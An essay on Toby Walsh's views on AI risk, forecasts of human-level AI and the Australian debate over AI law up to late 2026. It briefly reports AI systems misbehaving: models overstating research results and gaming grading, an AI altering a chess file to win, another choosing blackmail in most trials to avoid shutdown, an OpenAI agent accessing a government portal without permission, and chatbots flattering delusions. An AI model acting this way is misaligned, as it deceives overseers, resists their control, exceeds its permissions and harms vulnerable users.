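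The research group Epoch AI gave models a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Two of them had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

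Walsh's description of the field in 2016 is therefore out of date, since AI now contributes substantially to improving AI. His distinction still holds to some extent, because models that speed up well-defined work did poorly when they had to come up with a new idea themselves. If progress stays at double its former pace, ten years of advances will take five, but an intelligence explosion would require each speed-up to cause another. METR's estimate covers too short a period to show whether that is happening.

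### When machines will match people

A slow arrival would give governments more time to prepare. In early 2017, Walsh surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). He asked them when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The table gives their median answers, alongside those from an earlier survey of 170 people by Vincent Müller and Bostrom.

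| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Müller and Bostrom (2012–13) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Walsh suspected that Müller and Bostrom's dates were early because 72 of their respondents came from a conference on general AI and might be predisposed to expect it soon. The readers he surveyed may have had a similar bias, since they found the survey through an article about a program beating top poker players and chose to take part. The experts' dates for a 90% chance are also unreliable because the last options were "after 2100" and "never".

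The survey records what people believed in 2017 and is weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. Walsh concluded from it that public expectations about the speed of progress might need to be lowered. By 2025 he was writing that the speed and scale of change had surprised him more than anything else about AI.

His own forecasts have moved both later and earlier. The 2016 paper implies superhuman AI between 2046 and 2056. In a keynote to business technology managers, reported in CIO's *'Don't worry about existential threat AI might pose'*, he said that matching the full range of human abilities would take "maybe 50 or 100 years, or ever". His 2018 book put the date at 2062, close to the AI experts' median. Walsh (2025), in *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, expected it in our children's lifetime and possibly in our own, which he called "exciting but scary".

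### From "not worried" to *God AI*

In February 2025 The Conversation published Walsh's essay *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity* (Walsh, 2025), under a headline saying that he was a professor of AI and "not worried". He described AI attacking power grids or designing a lethal pathogen, and noted that these scenarios require giving AI the ability to act in the world. Despite the headline, he called it "especially troubling" that companies were already selling AI agents. But he thought that existing safeguards against human attackers, such as checks on who can order dangerous DNA, would also help against AI. It was only after "putting agency aside" that he said superintelligence didn't greatly concern him, for three reasons.

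One of Walsh's arguments is that intelligence brings wisdom and humility. It sometimes does in people, but a machine could be very good at reaching its goals without ever questioning them. Another is that superintelligence already exists, in the form of companies and societies that hold far more knowledge than any individual, and it has not destroyed us. But companies are made up of people and need customers, so they have reasons to keep people alive that an AI system might lack.

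His third reason is that competition keeps powerful organisations in check. He later wrote that "my AGI is going to be competing against your AGI", where AGI means AI that matches human intelligence. This reason relies on his earlier argument against a singularity, because competition would not restrain a system that was far more capable than its rivals. Even competition between evenly matched systems might not protect people. Competition between humans has done little to help apes, which Walsh observed now depend on our goodwill.

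All three arguments rest on Walsh's view that clever people overestimate intelligence, and that power is the real danger. An AI that can only answer questions has little power, however brilliant it is, but companies and governments have strong reasons to give it more. Intelligence can also be used to gain power, for instance through persuasion, which is why Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, worries about machines that are good at manipulation.

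*God AI*, published in Australia in September 2026, takes extinction more seriously. In his review for The Point, *Build god then we'll talk* (2026), Bill Browne writes that Walsh expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime, and explains why people are rightly concerned that it could kill everyone. Walsh also gives reasons why such AI might never arrive. For example, bees are intelligent, but nobody expects them to create something smarter than a bee. The American publisher's description, in NetGalley's *God AI* (2026), says Walsh considers both extinction and great benefits "very real possibilities". Publishers' descriptions can exaggerate, but this one is consistent with Browne's account.

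Walsh seems to have grown more concerned, although much of his position is the same. He still thinks AI's promoters overrate intelligence and neglect power, and he compares superintelligence to corporations, as before. Browne thought the chapter on existential risk was the weakest because it spends too long on remote threats such as cobalt bombs and too little on disasters that could kill billions without ending the species. He also criticised Walsh for dismissing some of the people who fear extinction as "white male geeks" without explaining why their fears are wrong if his own are credible.

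The harms Walsh expects first do not require superintelligence. In the Big Issue he named a collapse of the AI investment bubble, lost jobs, and deepfakes and misinformation. *God AI* adds surveillance and automated killing in war, the subject of his weapons campaign.

### The King Midas problem

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an excerpt from *God AI*, Walsh and Osborne (2026) compare his wish to a badly thought-out prompt given to an advanced AI, which could have disastrous results. For example, an AI agent told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might make it harder to join the list. This danger does not require runaway self-improvement, so none of the six arguments from 2016 addresses it. It also counts against Walsh's hope that intelligence brings wisdom, since a system can find clever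 ways to carry out a request without regard for its purpose.

One answer is that a more intelligent system will understand what people mean, which helps with careless prompts but not with mistakes in training. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The scoring rule is then the badly worded wish, and a model may understand what its makers wanted but still pursue the score. In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

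Other researchers disagree widely about the odds. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Yampolskiy, whose conclusions in 2017 were fairly close to Walsh's, now puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton's estimate is 10% to 20%, but Bensinger and colleagues record that in 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. He told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

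## The dispute over Australian AI law

Australia has no general AI Act. The federal government mostly applies existing laws to AI, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and online safety, and amends them when it finds a gap. Walsh thinks the country also needs laws written specifically for AI. The government seemed to be moving toward such laws in 2024, changed its mind in 2025 and changed course again in 2026, most sharply after an OpenAI model accessed a government data portal without permission.

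### From mandatory guardrails to existing law

The UNSW AI Institute made a submission on AI regulation in 2023. In 2024 Walsh served on the temporary AI expert group. That year Ed Husic, then the industry minister, proposed mandatory guardrails, which would have been binding rules for high-risk uses of AI. The group gave its advice in private, so it is hard to tell how much of the proposal came from Walsh.

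A Senate committee on the adoption of AI, which began work in March 2024, favoured a similar approach. Its final report that November recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk uses. The government didn't respond until 1 April 2026, and by then its policy had changed.

Husic lost his ministry after the May 2025 election, and the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, urged the government to pause work on the guardrails. In August 2025 the government quietly dropped its plan for a permanent AI advisory body. It had already spent A$188,000 choosing 12 nominees from 275 applicants, Information Age reported from documents tabled in parliament. The loss of a standing panel of outside experts, selected but never used, matters more than the money.

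Ministers chose to build expertise inside the government instead. On 25 November 2025 they announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*. A week later they released the National AI Plan, which made existing law the basis for dealing with AI's harms. But the plan's chapter on regulation, the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, leaves room for new legislation, allowing for "targeted laws where needed".

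The safety institute has A$29.8 million over four years. It tests advanced models and advises ministers and regulators, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a company to fix or withdraw a model.

Walsh welcomed the institute but still wanted a dedicated law. Husic, too, kept arguing for an AI Act after losing his post. According to Information Age, Alex Hawke, then the Opposition's industry spokesman, said the institute did not make up for the government's "dithering".

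### Walsh at the National Press Club

Walsh put his case most fully in an address in Canberra on 25 February 2026, which the National Press Club of Australia's *Scientia Professor Toby Walsh* lists as "AI, boom or doom". He compared the benefits of AI to those of electricity, but spent much of the speech on harms already happening, including scams, job losses, deepfakes, dangerous medical advice, "nudify" software that makes fake naked pictures of real people, and the use of music and books, including his own, to train AI without payment.

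Walsh was angriest about chatbots and mental health. The parents of Adam Raine, an American 16-year-old who killed himself, are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. Walsh said the company had removed safeguards so that people would keep using the product. He also said Australians were writing to him about chatbots that confirmed their own or their relatives' wild theories. He argued that companies design chatbots to agree with users because this makes more money.

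Walsh demanded new laws to deal with "fresh harms". He asked what made Australia so special that it could enjoy AI's benefits without the kind of laws other nations were introducing. He said the government had ignored "almost all" of his advice, and that he and his colleagues from the expert group would from now on give their advice in public.

Some of the figures in the speech need qualifying:

- Walsh said that 1.2 million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's own estimate, from October 2025, was 0.15% of weekly users, which comes to 1.2 million if there are 800 million of them. The number shows how many people in distress use ChatGPT. It doesn't show how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed.
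- He said that 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or more than US$16 billion, came from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The two numbers agree with each other, since Meta's revenue that year was about US$164 billion. But the internal documents, which Reuters had obtained, gave a projection, and Meta called it rough and too inclusive.
- He put Australia's spending on research and development at 1.68% of GDP and said it should double to match other OECD countries. Doubling it would give 3.36%, well above the OECD average of about 2.7%.

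Walsh also said that over five years Canada had invested about six times as much in AI as Australia, and Singapore 15 times as much, according to UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026). Canada has about one and a half times as many people as Australia, so it invested roughly four times as much per person. Singapore has less than a quarter as many people as Australia, so it invested more than 60 times as much per person.

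Both ratios depend on what counts as investment in AI. In its reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) listed A$431 million in research grants, graduate training, help for small businesses and school pilots, plus A$1 billion from an industrial fund for "critical technologies including AI". Counting the whole fund would more than triple the total, although much of the money may go to other technologies. If Walsh left the fund out, including it would cut Canada's lead from six times to less than two, and Singapore's from 15 times to between four and five. Singapore would still be far ahead for its size, so his broader complaint about low investment would still hold, but his comparison with Canada would be much weaker.

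Walsh and the government largely agreed on building AI in Australia. The day before Walsh's address, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, warned that without local AI the country would "rent the platforms, import the intelligence, and export the profits". Sue Keay, the UNSW AI Institute's director, has made much the same economic argument.

### The case for relying on existing law

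Charlton gives the fullest defence of the government's position in *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*. He argued that AI will affect every part of the economy, so a single AI authority would overlap with every existing regulator. Either two bodies would do the same work, or existing regulators would stop feeling responsible for it. For instance, a medical regulator already knows how to judge whether a device is safe, and shouldn't hand the job to AI specialists just because the device contains a neural network.

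This is a good argument against having one agency regulate all uses of AI. It is a much weaker argument against a regulator for the companies that build the most advanced models, because those models have no single use and so no existing agency is clearly responsible for them.

Charlton's other objection was that a single AI Act could be out of date as soon as it passed. That is true of an Act full of technical detail, but parliament can write lasting duties, such as testing products and reporting accidents, into the Act and leave the details to regulations, which are easier to change. Existing laws can also become outdated, and amending several may take longer than amending one.

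He also argued that the greatest risk was unpredictable policy, with governments swinging from enthusiasm to backlash, and that businesses needed certainty. The government has not done well by this standard, as it proposed guardrails in 2024, dropped them in 2025 and promised mandatory standards and a regulator in 2026.

In July 2026 an article from the ADM+S Centre, a national research centre on automated decision-making, partly answered Walsh's question about what makes Australia special. It pointed out that Japan had chosen voluntary guidance and that Australia's softer approach seemed to fit international trends. Australia was therefore not an exception, although Japan's choice doesn't show that the approach works. The article also called for the government to do much more about misinformation, deepfakes and unsafe health apps.

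The government was less alarmed about jobs than Walsh was. Its April response cited an official 2025 study, which found that only 4% of the workforce was in occupations with high exposure to automation and forecast no major effects for at least ten years. The study based these conclusions on the abilities of GPT-4, released in 2023, so it is a poor guide to what current AI can do.

The government does take more distant risks seriously. In his mid-2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton separated everyday harms, such as unsafe products and unfair automated decisions, from "frontier" risks, such as help with biological weapons and systems that pursue goals nobody intended. He described an AI that cheated at chess by altering the file that stored the pieces' positions, and another that chose blackmail in 96% of trials when a simulated company planned to shut it down. He said the safety institute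 was already testing advanced models and had signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts. It was also studying how AI agents interact in large numbers, since each may behave properly while the whole system goes wrong, as in a traffic jam.

Charlton promised "faster rules", by which he meant that regulators who know their sectors would apply existing laws. But he also compared unaligned AI to aircraft, which need a certificate of airworthiness to fly. That comparison supports giving somebody stronger powers, because an aviation regulator can ground a plane, while the institute he was describing can only report that a model is unsafe.

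### What existing law does about deepfakes and chatbots

In August 2024 parliament amended the Criminal Code to make clear that the offence of sharing sexual images without consent also covers images created or altered with AI or other technology, such as deepfake nudes. Walsh cites the amendment as proof that AI requires new laws, while the government cites it as evidence that targeted changes to existing laws are enough.

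Both sides are partly right. Parliament had to legislate, but it did so without an AI Act. The resulting law is arguably better for being general, because a victim suffers the same harm whether the offender used an AI model or ordinary photo-editing software.

However, the offence applies to the person who shares the picture, not to the company whose software made it. The government has promised to restrict access to nudify tools through app stores and search engines, but anyone who knows a tool's web address could still use it. The government has also introduced a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing harm to their users. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists risk assessments, protections for children and measures against seriously harmful material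 among the bill's main provisions.

AI-specific law could go further by requiring developers of image models to test whether their models can produce deepfake nudes and to block that use before release. This would matter most for models that people download and run on their own computers without going through an online service, but it would be hard to enforce against an anonymous developer overseas. For deepfake nudes, a strong duty of care would therefore probably achieve most of what the law can.

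Chatbots that encourage suicide are a harder case for the government. A family can sue under general law, as the Raines are doing in the US, but only after a death, and it must prove that the chatbot contributed. Australia's online safety regulator has registered industry codes that require companion chatbots to protect children from material on suicide and self-harm, but they don't deal with an adult whose chatbot spends months agreeing with his delusions.

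The harm in such a case comes from a pattern of behaviour over many conversations, none of which need contain anything illegal. A law written for AI could require companies to test how their models treat vulnerable people over long periods, report serious incidents, and get approval before weakening a safeguard. The duty of care might achieve some of this. Fraser (2026), an academic who writes on AI governance, listed it among the safety priorities that ministers announced in July and described it as addressing risks from AI as well as other digital services. How much it achieves will depend largely on whether its risk assessments have to cover what a chatbot says over time or only the content that people post and share. Walsh's argument for new law is stronger here than on deepfakes, but the new law need not be a single AI Act.

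### Albanese's standards and the new committee

In his speech *AI in Australia's interests* on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Albanese (2026) promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with legislation due in early 2027. He also set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the work. In its *Australian AI Update*, the law firm White & Case interpreted the speech as a sign that enforceable, AI-specific obligations were coming.

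Most of the detail had little to do with the harms Walsh raised in his address. Large new data centres would have to pay for their grid connections, put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and limit their water use. Albanese also said the government did not want to legislate for every possible risk, because this could drive investment away.

Copyright was the exception. Albanese said that training AI on Australian work without the artist's control was "theft", a word Walsh had used in February. But the government had already refused in October 2025 to give AI companies a copyright exemption for training, and the creative industries had lobbied hard on the issue.

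On 20 August parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on AI to examine the technology's economic, legal, security and social effects. The Opposition had proposed the committee, and Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support for it in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Lawyers at Clayton Utz noted that the government had ruled out a single economy-wide framework for AI, but they expected the committee to ask whether high-risk uses needed further guardrails (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026).

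In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the public did not learn of it until September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee in early October. He said staff could now stop a model's training if the model used the internet in ways it shouldn't, and that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of such incidents.

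In The Guardian on 7 October, Walsh called it "disappointing" that the committee hadn't asked Kwon a few harder questions. A week later the Australia Institute, a think tank, raised similar doubts on its website in an article headed "An exercise in scrutiny, or a corporate sales pitch?" (The Point's *AI Select Committee*).

Walsh appeared before the committee himself on 21 October. Its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh hadn't sent members the tough questions he thought they should ask, according to *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026). Questions sent before the hearing would have been more useful than criticism after it. But a parliamentary committee is responsible for its own preparation, and Walsh had said in February that he would now give his advice in public and expected politicians to find it uncomfortable.

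His article doesn't seem to have set the committee's direction. On 12 October, before he gave evidence, the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the letter recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. The letter also called for security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. One senator worried that the government had vetted the letter, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

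### The November regulator and Walsh's influence

On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for companies that build frontier AI (the most advanced models). These companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. He also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review the government ordered after the Medicare breach, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

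The joint committee delivered its final report later that month, with more than 40 recommendations. It supported the proposed regulator and called for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, payment for creators whose work trains AI models, and penalties for companies that don't pay. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that none of this is law yet.

The government has therefore moved a long way towards Walsh's position, but there is little evidence that he caused the change. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the package as a response to the breach. The rapid review and the committee's October letter had called for similar measures, and even OpenAI accepted compulsory reporting. The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* shows that unions also backed the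 change. Walsh had asked for AI-specific law before any of this happened, and years of public argument may have made the idea easier for politicians to accept, but that kind of influence is very hard to measure.

The new rules also differ from what he asked for in February. They focus on the security and behaviour of frontier models, while most of the harms he described in his address came from ordinary products such as chatbots, advertisements and image generators. A company could therefore pass an independent evaluation for dangerous capabilities and still sell a chatbot that flatters unhappy people.

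The similarity between Walsh's and Albanese's arguments about social media is equally weak evidence. Both say that governments acted too late on social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. But Albanese had announced the ban on social media for under-16s in September 2024, so he probably didn't need Walsh to suggest the comparison. If Walsh changed any particular policy, he most likely did so through the expert group in 2024, when he had direct access to the government and it was still planning mandatory guardrails.
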